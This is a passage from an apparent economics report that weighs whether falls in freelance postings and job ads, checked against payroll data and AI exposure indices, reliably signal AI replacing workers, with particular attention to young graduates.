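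This is probably because a client buys a finished product. If a cheap freelancer with ChatGPT can write an article almost as well as an expensive one, the client stops paying extra for a good reputation. An employer also pays a senior employee for other things, such as decisions about what the firm should write in the first place. Anyone who had used these results to predict who would suffer in ordinary jobs would therefore have warned the wrong people. Teutloff and colleagues did find a pattern closer to the payroll data in fields where AI helps experts work faster. In those fields, posts for novices fell by 15% relative to unaffected work, while posts for more experienced freelancers hardly changed.

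Liu and colleagues found that freelancers' bids fell by less than job posts, so the average exposed project attracted about 15% more bids. Many freelancers also moved towards programming, which paid about 44% more per project on this platform and which ChatGPT had made easier to learn. Most of the movement came from freelancers who had already earned money on the platform. Programming's share of their bids rose by 11 percentage points, while it fell slightly among those with no earlier earnings.

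Freelancers who kept relying on exposed work lost roughly a fifth of their income from the platform, while those who moved into programming did not lose income on average. This doesn't establish that moving would have helped the others, because the people who moved were already more successful. Demand for programming also fell by about as much as demand for other exposed work, and more freelancers were now competing for it.

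When displaced writers bid for programming work, freelance programmers' earnings can fall even if AI has replaced no programmers. Job posts are therefore a better measure of demand, since clients decide whether to post them. Contracts and earnings are more useful for tracking how freelancers are doing.

### What has happened since 2023

The early studies ended in 2023, when ChatGPT was less than a year old. The best evidence on later contracts comes from *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, in which Siddiq and Zhang (2026) followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers through 2.26 million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. They estimate that contracts for translation services, the most exposed categories, fell by 7.0% relative to unexposed ones after ChatGPT's release. The gap was 9.6% in the last four quarters, so the effect was still growing more than three years after the release.

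These percentages understate the loss. Siddiq and Zhang add one to every count before taking logarithms, because more than half of the quarterly figures for individual freelancers are zero. The 7.0% is therefore a fall in the count plus one. For a freelancer with one contract a quarter, a 7% fall takes that sum from 2 to 1.86, which means 14% fewer contracts.

The sample is a larger weakness. Siddiq and Zhang collected all the profiles they could find in March 2026 and kept the quarter that had a contract in 2022. This excludes freelancers who had closed their accounts, which hides some of the worst losses. It also excludes everyone who started after 2022. If clients moved translation work to newcomers, established translators would lose contracts even though the amount of work had not changed.

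Siddiq and Zhang found that clients in categories exposed to AI had come to care more about price. By the final year, demand had shifted towards cheaper freelancers, and a strong profile brought in less extra work than before. AI may therefore reduce what clients will pay for skill before it reduces the number of contracts.

*Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) looked at the clients' side, using records of spending by thousands of firms from Ramp, the business payments company where Stevens works. The share of that spending that went to freelance marketplaces fell from 0.66% in late 2021 to 0.14% in the third quarter of 2025, while the share that went to OpenAI and Anthropic rose from zero to 2.85%. More than half of the firms that used the marketplaces in spring 2022 spent nothing on them three years later.

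Stevens concludes that firms replaced freelancers with AI at very low cost. Among the firms that had relied most on freelancers, each dollar drop in marketplace spending was accompanied by a three-cent rise in AI spending. But these firms had put at least 75% of their spending into freelance marketplaces in one quarter of 2022. Few businesses spend like that for long, so the share would probably have fallen a great deal without AI. Stevens acknowledges that it was already unusually high in late 2021. In the next group of firms, the rise in AI spending was 30 cents per dollar, and neither figure includes the time employees spend using AI.

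Stevens's paper also dates ChatGPT's release to October 2022, a month early, and counts the whole third quarter as part of the AI period. Total spending on the marketplaces did not start falling until the third quarter of 2024, long after the early studies had found falls in posts. Before then, the marketplaces' share of firms' spending could have fallen simply because firms were spending more on other things.

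The most recent evidence comes from employees of OpenAI and Upwork, companies with a large stake in the findings. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026) compares how people use ChatGPT with what clients post on Upwork. Content writing accounted for 14.5% of sampled ChatGPT conversations but only 1.3% of Upwork posts. Between the first half of 2023 and the first half of 2025, content-writing posts fell at more than twice the rate of Upwork posts as a whole.

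Of 63 categories, 43 fit a simple pattern of replacement. They either lost share on Upwork while people used ChatGPT heavily for them, or gained share while people used it relatively little. Of the other 20, six gained share despite heavy ChatGPT use and 14 lost share despite light use. The pattern is a little stronger than it seems, because Chin and colleagues divided both ChatGPT use and later posts by each category's share of posts in early 2023. Underestimating this starting share would inflate both figures and make heavy ChatGPT use appear to go with growth, but they found the opposite.

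A bigger problem is that their comparison starts in early 2023, after ChatGPT's release. By then clients had already stopped posting some of the work that AI could do, so the comparison misses the first part of the decline. Chin and colleagues also describe the results as associations and do not claim that ChatGPT caused them.

They put more emphasis on AI creating work. Posts that involve AI had fixed budgets about 52% higher than other posts in the same category and month. Their hourly rates were only 1.5% higher, but freelancers hired by the hour for these posts worked 41% more hours in the first 90 days. These figures suggest that AI projects are larger, not that the same work pays better. They don't show that AI increased the total amount of freelance work, since clients who post AI projects may be larger or more ambitious than other clients.

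### When the comparison group changes too

How much work disappears in a 24% relative fall depends on how demand for unaffected work changes. Teutloff and colleagues report that posts for unaffected work grew by 17% after ChatGPT's release. They subtract 24% from 17% and conclude that posts for replaceable work fell by 7%. But the changes have to be multiplied, and 1.17 × 0.76 is about 0.89, so the actual fall was about 11%. Less than half of the 24% was therefore work that had disappeared, and the rest was growth that replaceable work had missed.

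If the platform was growing for reasons unrelated to AI, writing would have grown too, so it makes sense to count the missed growth. But if clients used some of the money they saved on writing to buy design work, AI caused part of the growth, and the 24% overstates the loss to writers.

Posts for data entry, the comparison group, also fell on the platform Demirci and colleagues studied. They dropped by roughly a fifth in the average country and week, while writing posts dropped by nearly two-fifths. Data entry is also an odd choice of comparison because AI can do much of it. Chin and colleagues found that data entry and transcription lost more than a fifth of their share of Upwork posts in the year to the first half of 2026. If AI was already replacing data entry in 2023, the 21% estimate is too small.

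### Changes on the platform itself

A single platform's records cannot show whether a client has switched to AI or gone elsewhere. A firm that finds a good writer on Upwork may hire that writer directly next time and avoid the platform's fee. Stevens would also record this as a fall in freelance spending, although the writer still has the work. Over nearly the same months, data entry shrank on the platform Demirci and colleagues studied, while unaffected work grew on the one Teutloff and colleagues studied. Some clients may have moved from one to the other. This would distort the comparisons only if clients for exposed work moved more than other clients did.

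Platforms also change their fees, rules and marketing. Teutloff and colleagues say they cannot rule out an effect from such changes, though traffic to the platform stayed about the same when ChatGPT came out. A higher fee on small projects is unlikely to explain their result. Projects of up to three weeks made up 51% of posts for replaceable work and 48% for unaffected work, so the fee would have affected both about equally. A marketing campaign for AI services or software development would be harder to detect.

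On the platform that Teutloff and colleagues studied, software suggests skill tags based on each post's title, and the company sometimes renames the tags. As a result, some skills seemed to vanish while almost identical ones appeared. The researchers merged the affected groups, but someone who tracked a tag such as "article writing" without doing so could mistake a new name for a collapse in demand.

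### Whether ordinary jobs followed

Freelance work is an early signal only if it fell before ordinary employment in the same kind of work did. There is little evidence of this sequence in the occupations where freelance work fell most.

| Kind of work | Freelance platforms | Ordinary jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | Posts down 30% relative to other work by mid-2023, and content writing still losing share in 2026 | Most studies group writers with other exposed occupations |
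| Translation | Posts for Western European languages down 23% by 2023, and contracts probably still falling in 2026 | Most studies group translators with other exposed occupations |
| Coding | Posts down 21% relative to other work by mid-2023, with mixed changes since | Ads fell from early 2022 and were growing again by 2026 |
| Customer service | A small category that gained share in the year to mid-2026 | Fewer young workers |

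Writing and translation should be the best test, but many writers and translators are self-employed, so payroll records miss much of their work. A fall in work on Upwork may be the main effect of AI on these occupations rather than an early sign of later job losses.

For coding, freelance platforms did not give the earlier signal. Ads for software developers had been falling for months before ChatGPT came out, and freelance posts for software fell relative to other work only afterwards. The case for freelance posts as an early signal is stronger if we exclude the part of the decline that higher interest rates or earlier over-hiring could explain. After the Stanford researchers allowed for changes at each firm, the gap for young workers in exposed jobs in their payroll data became notable only in 2024, which would put the freelance fall about a year ahead. But the Stanford result covers many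 exposed occupations, not only coding, and one episode is not enough to establish a reliable lead.

Anyone who extrapolated the freelance decline would also have missed the recovery in ads for developers. In Upwork's own figures, web development's share of posts fell by 2.0 percentage points in the year to the first half of 2026, while mobile development's rose by 2.3 points. AI may have taken over simple website work and made apps cheap enough for more clients to order.

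Freelance data would have missed customer service, which accounts for much of the fall in young workers that Dominski and colleagues found. Customer service was not among the kinds of freelance work in which researchers found large early falls, probably because firms run call centres with their own staff or through contractors and rarely hire one agent at a time on Upwork. The platforms gave a better signal for office support, since data entry and virtual assistance both lost share on Upwork.

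Freelance data also overstate any effect on the whole economy. Writing, software and engineering made up almost half of the posts on the platform Demirci and colleagues studied before ChatGPT. Liberty Street Economics reports that less than 10% of US workers and vacancies are in occupations with an exposure score of 0.4 or more, and that 40% of workers are in jobs with no measured exposure. If AI cut demand for exposed work by 20%, total demand would fall by 10% in a market where half the work is exposed, but by only 2% where a tenth is.

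Some of the clients are also unusual. In an article for Imperial College London, Zhu describes ghostwriters in Kenya who earned a living writing essays for students in the United States until the students turned to ChatGPT. Employers don't hire staff to do this work, so its loss can't be used to predict changes in payroll employment.

Freelance work can even fall because employees are doing more of it themselves. Teutloff and colleagues suggest this as a reason for the fall in job posts for novices, since firms' junior staff may now do the work with AI. For example, a marketing assistant who used to order blog posts from a freelancer can draft them with ChatGPT instead. The freelancer loses the work, but the assistant's job is, if anything, more secure. Although AI has replaced the freelancer in this case, the fall in freelance work would be a false alarm about ordinary employment.

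The freelance data are therefore better evidence that AI can replace paid work than that it will replace employees. They could become more useful if researchers repeated Teutloff and colleagues' comparison of projects by length, using data up to 2026. In 2023 the fall in posts was clear only for projects of three weeks or less. AI agents can now handle much longer tasks, so if replacement is moving towards ordinary jobs, posts for projects of several months should be falling too.

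## Checking postings against later employment

A fall in job ads is a useful warning only if a fall in hiring or employment follows it. Economists can check this for the whole economy using US records that go back to 1951. There has been only one episode involving AI, and the payroll data have only recently covered a long enough period of it to compare with the ads.

### The record before AI

From 1951 until the late 2000s, the Conference Board, a US business research group, published a monthly index of help-wanted ads in 51 newspapers. The Commerce Department classed the index as a leading indicator at business cycle peaks and a lagging one at troughs, meaning that ads usually began to fall before a recession started but recovered only after it had ended.

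The index was also misleading from the mid-1990s on, because employers were moving their advertising online and newspaper ads declined even when firms were hiring. Barnichon's *Building a Composite Help-Wanted Index* (2010) combined print and online ads to correct for this.

The official survey of openings, JOLTS, began only in December 2000, so it covers few turning points.

| Episode | Openings turned | Employment turned | Lead |
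|---|---|---|---|
| Fall before the 2008 recession | During 2007 | Early 2008 | Several months |
| Recovery from it | July 2009 | February 2010 | 7 months |
| Pandemic | Spring 2020 | Spring 2020 | None |
| Fall after the pandemic boom | March 2022 | No comparable fall | False alarm |

The last episode is the biggest problem for using job ads as an early warning of AI replacing workers. Job openings fell from about 12 million in March 2022 to under 8 million by autumn 2024, while employment rose by more than five million.

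Economists had disagreed about how much such a fall would raise unemployment. *Bad News for the Fed from the Beveridge Space* (Blanchard, Domash and Summers, 2022) argued that US vacancies had never fallen substantially without a substantial rise in unemployment. *What Does the Beveridge Curve Tell Us about the Likelihood of a Soft Landing?* (Figura and Waller, 2022) was more optimistic, suggesting that openings could drop from 7% of all jobs to 4.6% while unemployment rose by only about one percentage point. When openings reached that level in 2024, unemployment had risen by little more than half a point, less than even Figura and Waller had expected.

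A likely reason is that many of the openings in 2022 were for jobs employers could not fill, so withdrawing those ads did not reduce hiring. Fewer people were also quitting, so firms had fewer workers to replace.

In the mid-2010s, the Conference Board's count of online job ads fell relative to the official count of job openings. Cajner and Ratner (2016), in *A Cautionary Note on the Help Wanted Online Data*, traced part of the gap to Craigslist, a classified-ads site that had raised its prices for job ads.

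More recently, job ads on Indeed were below their level of a year earlier for almost four years, until September 2026. Yet new claims for unemployment benefit were under 200,000 a week that month, which Berger (2026) describes in *High Frequency Labor Market Indicators (9/24)* as a sign of very few layoffs. Berger also points out that ads had stopped falling long before the annual comparison turned positive, so anyone who relied on that comparison would have thought the decline was continuing well after it had ended.

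### Young workers in the payroll data

*Canaries in the Coal Mine*, the Stanford study of records from the payroll company ADP, provides the most detailed evidence on what happened to employment. It follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers each month. The study ranks occupations by their beta scores and divides them into five groups.

Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. The study's main figure compares the two:

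*shortfall = 1 − (0.89 ÷ 1.10) ≈ 19%*

Exposed occupations thus had 19% fewer young workers than if their numbers had kept pace with those in less exposed occupations. Only about half of this gap is an actual fall in jobs, and the rest is growth in the less exposed occupations. Some of that growth may have come from people who would otherwise have worked in exposed ones. A graduate who becomes a shop assistant instead of an analyst adds to both the fall and the growth, which makes the gap larger than the loss of analyst jobs alone.

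Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. In the two most exposed groups, employment of people aged 35 to 49 grew by about 10%. This is evidence against explanations in which a whole occupation shrinks, but weaker evidence against a general hiring freeze, because a freeze would leave most people of that age in their jobs.

Job ads can give an early warning only if employment adjusts through hiring, and it mainly did. Both hiring and departures have slowed since 2022 in every age group. Among young workers, departures slowed at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed, so layoffs cannot explain the employment gap between them. The difference in hiring rates between these occupations opened after 2022.

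The study cannot link job ads to employment at the same firm because ADP removes employers' names. Researchers therefore cannot check whether the firms that stopped advertising for juniors were the ones that later employed fewer of them.

### How well the 19% holds up

Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared their payroll results with the American Community Survey, a large government household survey. In the payroll data, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 13.2 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth between 2022 and 2024. The survey showed a relative fall of only 2.2 points, with a margin of error running from a fall of 5.5 points to a rise of 1.1, so it is consistent with no relative fall.

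The two sources agree much more closely in professional, information and financial services, where the gap was 23 points in the payroll data and 21 in the survey. They differ most in education, health and public administration. The Census Bureau changed the way it weights the survey in 2024, which may account for some of the difference. ADP's sample also over-represents large firms and exposed occupations. The 19% figure is therefore believable for office industries, but it is not a reliable estimate for all young Americans.

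The gap between the most and least exposed fifths also shrank, from 18 points to 9, when the researchers compared occupations with similar shares of graduates. In a second sample of firms it fell from 19 points to 6, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The researchers suggest that AI may be best at the kind of knowledge people learn in formal education, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect. Or graduates may have had a bad few years for other reasons, such as pandemic disruption to their education, in which case the smaller figure is the better estimate.

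The Stanford researchers' adjustment for remote work mattered less, reducing the gap from 18 points to 15. This conflicts with Lambert and Schindler's finding that remote work accounts for most of the apparent AI effect. The Stanford researchers repeated that analysis as closely as they could with payroll data and still found a link with AI. The results may differ because Lambert and Schindler used online profiles and ads instead of payroll data. They may also differ because one study defined juniors by age and the other by job level.

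The end of the pandemic boom explains part of the longer decline. Employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations, relative to the least exposed, rose 13 points from its 2018–19 level to a peak in mid-2020 and has since fallen 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the boom and were complete by November 2022. The other 17 took relative employment below its pre-pandemic level, so the end of the boom does not explain them.

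### The lead implied by the 2022 peak

US job ads for the occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022. Iscenko and Curto Millet regard the fall in employment from November 2022 as a delayed result of the decline in ads, because firms stopped replacing people who left. On that reading, ads led employment by seven or eight months, similar to their lead before and after the 2008 recession.

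The figure depends on what one counts as the turn in employment.

| Turn in young people's employment in exposed jobs | Date | Compared with the peak in ads |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the fall, according to Iscenko and Curto Millet | November 2022 | 7–8 months later |
| Gap becomes notable after allowing for changes at each firm | 2024 | About two years later |
| Peak relative to less exposed jobs | Mid-2020 | Nearly two years earlier |

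The November date is less exact than it looks. The Stanford charts set employment to 1 in that month because ChatGPT came out then, which makes the month look like a turning point whether or not it was one. The last row compares a relative peak in employment with an absolute peak in ads, so it is not a fair comparison either. The New York Fed's study found that ads for exposed jobs had also begun to diverge from other ads before 2022. The dates do not establish a lead that anyone could rely on next time.

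Even if postings reliably fell before employment did, that would not show that AI was the cause. Suppose a firm has 1,000 workers, of whom about 30 leave each month, and hires 40 people a month at the height of a boom. It then cuts its ads so that monthly hires fall by two each month, to 38, then 36, and so on. Employment keeps rising until hires drop to about 30, which takes roughly five months, and then starts to fall. Ads would start falling about five months before employment whether the firm was reacting to AI, interest rates or the loss of a large customer.

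In this case, the fact that postings fell before employment counts against AI as the original cause. Postings for exposed occupations peaked in March 2022, the same month as total US openings and eight months before ChatGPT was released. The more of the later fall in employment one attributes to the drop in postings during 2022, the less of it can be attributed to AI.

The later widening of the gap is better evidence for AI, but it is not decisive. The Stanford measure grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026. In the earlier example, a single permanent 20% cut in hiring shrinks the youngest group by 15% after three years and 20% after four. A cut in mid-2022 that affected only exposed occupations would therefore have produced almost the same figures. The close match is partly luck, since in the example everyone joins at 22 and nobody leaves early. Still, the gap could have widened this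 much without firms replacing more young workers each year.

If there was one lasting cut in 2022, the gap should soon stop growing, at about its present size, because almost everyone now aged 22 to 25 started work after the cut. If AI is instead replacing more entry-level work each year, the gap should keep widening through 2027. The Stanford researchers update their figures monthly, so this is easy to check.

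### Graduates in Texas

Texas comes closest to having data on both job ads and employment outcomes. Dodini and Smith found that ads for occupations exposed to AI had fallen there, and they also examined state administrative records. They report that AI automation seems to have affected the employment and earnings of recent graduates from Texas universities, and that some current students have changed what they study.

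Their article gives no figures for these effects, so readers cannot tell whether the damage to graduates was in proportion to the fall in ads or how long after the fall it came. The students' response will also make later data harder to interpret. If fewer people study computing, firms will hire fewer computing graduates in a few years, even if demand for them has recovered.

Other Dallas Fed research used the Current Population Survey to compare workers aged 20 to 24 with those aged 25 to 55. It found little sign of widespread disruption, but some decline in employment among young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. Tyler Atkinson, an economist there, argues that employment among people under 25 fell because new entrants had trouble finding work, not because of layoffs. A fall in job ads should affect new entrants first.

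Pay has not followed the same pattern. The Dallas Fed reports that wages in exposed industries are not falling, and the Stanford study found little difference in base pay between more and less exposed jobs. This is only mild evidence against a fall in demand for young workers. One might expect a sharp fall to weaken their pay, but firms are often reluctant to cut pay, and base pay leaves out bonuses and shares.

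### France, Denmark and Canada

In October 2026, *Generative AI*, a Banque de France post by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, reported that hiring of young people on permanent contracts had fallen more in exposed occupations since the end of 2022. The study covers more than 1,500 occupations, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026). Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the fall at about 75,000 permanent hires a year for people aged 21 to 29.

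Fewer contracts also ended, and total employment at firms that used AI intensively did not differ significantly from that at other firms. A firm that hires fewer people can stay the same size if fewer leave. But people looking for a first job at the firms that used AI intensively have fewer chances.

The effects of AI on hiring are hard to separate from those of remote work in France, as they are in the United States and Britain. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) reports a 28% fall in junior hiring in office occupations, and says that jobs people can do from home are also easier to automate. That may be true, but it also means that we can't tell from the 28% fall alone whether AI or remote work is responsible.

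The Danish evidence is more reassuring. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations about their use of chatbots and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. It found no significant effect on either, and could rule out average effects larger than 1%. According to SIEPR's summary of the Danish work, AI has changed people's tasks and use of time, but not yet their employment, hours or earnings.

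The Danish result contradicts the Stanford study less directly than it seems to. Workers who answer a survey about AI at their job have already been hired. If a Danish bank keeps all its analysts but stops recruiting new ones, the existing analysts' pay and hours do not change. The result is strong evidence that chatbots had not harmed the people using them, but much weaker evidence about people still trying to get hired.

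A Statistics Canada study found little evidence that AI was responsible for the decline in youth hiring in Canada, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026) adds that hiring of young people also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI. Someone who had watched only ads for exposed occupations would have missed the decline elsewhere and might have blamed AI.

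### Right about entrants, wrong about total employment

A fall in ads can correctly predict trouble for new graduates and still be a false alarm about employment as a whole. In the Stanford data, people aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of workers, and about 57% of them were in the two most exposed groups of occupations in November 2022. A 19% shortfall among them therefore amounts to at most

*0.10 × 0.57 × 0.19 ≈ 1%*

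of all jobs in the sample. Total employment at these firms grew by about 6% over the same period, and even the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4%. A loss of 1% would be very hard to notice in the total, but it could still be serious for the graduates concerned. According to SIEPR, unemployment among recent US graduates reached 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 points in three years.

Employers' reports are consistent with AI having a small effect on total employment. SIEPR notes that only 5% of firms in a Census Bureau survey said AI had affected their employment, and that as many reported gains as losses. In an Atlanta Fed survey, 80% of executives said their AI investments had not yet changed headcount or improved productivity.

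In an August 2025 New York Fed survey, 12% of service firms that used AI said they had hired fewer people because of it in the previous six months, and only 1% said they had laid anyone off, according to Liberty Street Economics' *Are Businesses Scaling Back Hiring Due to AI?* (2025). But 11% said they had hired more because of it. Some firms were doing both, so a firm's ads for one kind of worker could fall without any change in its total.

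The same survey shows how poorly firms predict layoffs. In 2024, about 13% of service firms expected to lay off workers because of AI within six months. A year later, 1% reported such layoffs, though the later survey asked only about the six months to August 2025 and would have missed any in the previous autumn. The gap is still so wide that most of the expected layoffs probably never happened. In 2025, 13% of service firms again expected to lay off workers because of AI.

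Anyone who issues a warning based on job ads should therefore state what it predicts. An 8% drop in ads might lead someone to predict that next year fewer graduates will find office jobs, or that office employment will fall, but so far the evidence supports only the first prediction.

### How often an alarm would be right

Even a fairly good indicator can be wrong more often than it is right. Suppose that AI is replacing workers in 200 out of 1,000 occupations, and that an alarm sounds when an occupation's ads fall by some set amount. It sounds in 80% of the occupations where AI is replacing workers, which is 160, and in 30% of the others, which is 240. So there are 400 alarms, of which 160 are right:

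*160 ÷ (160 + 240) = 40%*

The rates in this example are invented, because nobody has measured them for AI. The alarm catches four-fifths of the occupations where AI is replacing workers, but three out of five alarms are false. This is because there are four times as many occupations where AI isn't replacing workers, and any of them can trigger a false alarm.

How often the alarm is right depends heavily on how common substitution is. The same alarm would be right 12% of the time if AI were replacing workers in 5% of occupations, and 73% of the time if it were replacing them in half. Two people with different prior views of how common substitution is can therefore reasonably disagree about what the same fall in ads means.

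Silence is more informative. The alarm stays quiet in 600 occupations, and AI is replacing workers in only 40 of them, or 7%.

A second signal can help a lot if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. Suppose it is equally accurate and we check it in the 400 occupations the first signal flagged. It would also flag 80% of the 160 real cases and 30% of the 240 false ones.

| Evidence | AI replacing workers | AI not replacing workers | Chance that AI is replacing workers |
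|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| Alarm from ads | 160 | 240 | 40% |
| Both alarms, with independent mistakes | 128 | 72 | 64% |
| Alarm from ads, but not from the second signal | 32 | 168 | 16% |
| Alarms from ads and payrolls, with some shared mistakes | 128 | 136 | 48% |

When job postings and later employment both indicate substitution, they are right 64% of the time. When postings indicate it but later employment does not, the chance of substitution is 16%, lower than before checking the postings. Requiring both signals misses 72 of the 200 real cases, compared with 40 when using postings alone.

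A second signal whose mistakes are independent of the first's is hard to find. Another database of ads would not work, because a weak economy reduces ads in both. Payroll records seem more promising, but they would mainly catch false alarms caused by faulty data, not those caused by real slumps in hiring. Suppose that 80 of the 240 false alarms come from faults in the data, such as a job board that the scraper no longer covers, and the other 160 come from slumps unrelated to AI. Checking payrolls might rule out all but 8 of the first group, but it would confirm, say, 128 of the second, because employment also falls in a slump. When both signals raised an alarm, they would then be right only 48% of the time, as the last row of the table shows.

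The second signal has to depend on AI itself to rule out an ordinary slump. One option is to compare jobs where people use AI to automate tasks with jobs where they use it for assistance. Another is to check whether a firm's junior hiring falls soon after it adopts AI, as Hosseini and Lichtinger found. Higher interest rates could produce either pattern, but only by coincidence or if the firms and jobs that use AI most are also unusually sensitive to rates.

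Another drawback of using payrolls to confirm a warning from job ads is that they show a fall in employment only once it has begun, so anyone who waits for them loses the advance notice the ads were meant to give. A college might reasonably add AI training to a course on a 40% chance that jobs will fall, because the training would do little harm if the warning were wrong. Closing the course would be much harder to reverse, so it would make sense to wait for the payroll data.

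## Comparing the record with exposure indices

Researchers were ranking jobs by their exposure to AI years before anyone looked for its effects in job ads. So far these exposure indices have predicted employment poorly, apart from some success with young workers. If they predicted it well, a college deciding which courses to close could use an index and ignore the ads. It is unclear whether ads predict employment any better, because nobody appears to have tested the two on equal terms.

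### Two kinds of forecast

An exposure index identifies the jobs that AI may change, but not when they will change, and usually not whether demand for workers will rise or fall. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point out that most indices measure whether a technology could do a task, and leave out the economic, legal and social factors that decide how soon employers use it. Job ads, by contrast, show when demand for an occupation changed, but not what caused the change.

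Some newer scores, such as the one Dominski and colleagues built, change as AI improves. Lund and colleagues report that a 10-point rise in that score was associated with a fall in employment of 5.6 to 8.5 percentage points. A fall that large is hard to reconcile with payroll data showing that employment grew even in the most exposed fifth of occupations. These scores also track when AI becomes capable of doing certain work, but employers may act on that much later or not at all.

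Job ads and exposure indices are not independent either. Most studies of ads since ChatGPT use an index to decide which occupations to compare, so if the index puts an occupation in the wrong group, the result from the ads is wrong too. Both also single out office work. A fall in ads for exposed jobs therefore can't independently confirm that the index was right. To test that, researchers would have to follow each occupation's ads without first sorting the occupations by exposure.

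### Frey and Osborne's probabilities

The most famous index predates generative AI. In 2013, Frey and Osborne worked with machine-learning experts at an Oxford workshop to decide whether computers could do every task in each of 70 occupations. They answered yes for 37. They then used a statistical model to relate these answers to nine features of the jobs, such as manual dexterity, originality and persuasion, and to estimate the probability of automation for 702 occupations. They classed occupations with a probability of at least 0.7 as high risk. These occupations employed 47% of US workers.

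Frey and Osborne's 47% was the share of jobs they claimed technology could take over within a decade or two, but many people took it as a forecast of job losses. Coelli and Borland (2019), in *Behind the headline number*, note that Frey and Osborne made "no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated". According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026), US employment grew by 10.9% between 2015 and 2025. Nowhere near half of all jobs have disappeared, but that does not refute a claim about what computers could do.

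Coelli and Borland used an easier test, asking whether the probabilities helped explain which US occupations grew or shrank relative to others between 2013 and 2018. The probabilities added nothing to a simpler method economists already used, which sorts jobs by whether the work is routine and whether it is manual.

They also questioned the experts' answers. The experts at the workshop had judged accountants and auditors fully automatable, although the job includes interviewing staff and interpreting a company's accounts. That judgment looked mistaken in 2019 but looks less so now that AI can interpret documents. When an index's forecast has no firm date, its supporters can always say it was early rather than wrong. Frey and Osborne's "decade or two" runs until 2033.

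More recent data partly support the probabilities. In *Rethinking Automation Risk*, a Chicago Fed working paper, Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026) compared employment in 70 occupations in 2019 and 2024. Employment fell by an average of 3% in high-risk occupations and 6% in moderate-risk ones, and low-risk occupations did better than both. The number of telemarketers, whose probability was 0.99, fell by 51% and the number of switchboard operators by 47%, but 14 of the 36 high-risk occupations grew.

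These averages count every occupation equally, so small ones can distort them. Employment of fashion and other models rose by 131%, although Frey and Osborne gave the occupation a 98% chance of automation. Without this occupation, employment in high-risk occupations fell by about 6% on average, the same as in moderate-risk ones. The probabilities therefore separated the safest occupations from the rest, but not high risk from moderate. The sample is also unusual because it comes only from the top and bottom of a ranking of how useful Microsoft's Copilot is for each job.

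### Earlier AI, hiring and unemployment

Acemoglu, Autor, Hazell and Restrepo (2022) used US job ads to study exposure to earlier kinds of AI. According to Liu and Webber's summary, establishments more exposed to AI hired fewer people for non-AI jobs, but exposure had no relationship with employment or wages across whole occupations and industries. The losses may have been too small to show up in the totals, or other employers may have hired the people that exposed establishments did not hire. In either case, an index could have been accurate for individual workplaces and still have given a false alarm about an occupation.

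Employment figures can also miss some job losses, because employment doesn't change when an employer replaces workers who can't adapt to a new technology with others who can. Frank, Ahn and Moro (2023), in *AI exposure predicts unemployment risk*, therefore tested a dozen exposure scores against the probability that a worker was claiming unemployment benefit, using data on US occupations by state and month from 2010 to 2020.

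| What the model used | Share of variation in unemployment risk explained |
|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne's probabilities | 0.1% |
| Share of workers with a degree | 1.8% |
| Best single score | 10.7% |
| All scores together | 29.1% |
| Skills, education, state, year and time of year | 57.9% |
| The same, plus all scores | 76.2% |

The test is a little unfair to single scores because each one is the same in every state and month. Such a score can explain only lasting differences between occupations, not why unemployment rises in winter or is higher in Nevada than in Nebraska.

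The combined result probably makes the scores look more predictive than they are. The data contain 140,274 observations, close to the 148,104 expected from 22 broad occupational groups over 132 months in 50 states and Washington, DC. If there were only 22 groups, a regression with a dozen scores could fit most of the differences between them whatever the scores measured. Frank, Ahn and Moro checked the model by repeatedly holding back a tenth of the data, but the same groups probably also appeared in the other nine-tenths. To test whether the model can forecast, they would need to fit it to the early years and test it on the later ones.

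### Scores made for generative AI

Tests of the newer scores mostly look for an average difference between more and less exposed occupations. They include the Stanford payroll study, Anthropic's own test of observed exposure, and Frank's later work on unemployment claims. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (2026), by Edlich and Slok of the investment firm Apollo, drew on records of Claude use to study pay and employment. *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (2026) compared broad occupational groups across several countries.

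| Test | Score and sample | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Canaries in the Coal Mine* | Beta; 3.5–5 million US workers | Employment, November 2022 to June 2026 | 19% shortfall at ages 22–25, no comparable gap for experienced workers |
| Anthropic | Observed exposure; US household survey | Unemployment since ChatGPT | No significant difference |
| Frank and colleagues | Eloundou and colleagues' ratings; 22 US occupational groups | Risk of claiming benefits, 2015–25 | Under 0.1 percentage points more variation explained, after allowing for interest rates |
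| Broady and colleagues | Copilot scores; 73 US occupations | Employment, 2019–24 | Up 4% in the highest-scoring occupations, down 1% in the lowest |
| Edlich and Slok | Claude use; 321 US occupations | Employment and pay, 2015–25 | No detectable effect on employment, but slower real wage growth |
| *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* | International Labour Organization index; nine occupational groups | Employment growth | Faster growth in more exposed groups |

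Predicting that the most exposed occupations would shrink would have produced many false alarms. The Copilot comparison is weak evidence of this, because its scores come from use in 2024 and nobody could have used them to forecast the previous five years. In 2024, the last year of the comparison, employment did fall slightly in the highest-scoring occupations, from 8.66 million to 8.62 million, while it grew by 2.4% in the lowest-scoring ones.

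The international study also found signs of displacement despite the overall growth. In countries and years with more AI-related hiring, exposed groups grew more slowly relative to others. All six versions of the estimate had the same sign, but only two were statistically significant by the usual test.

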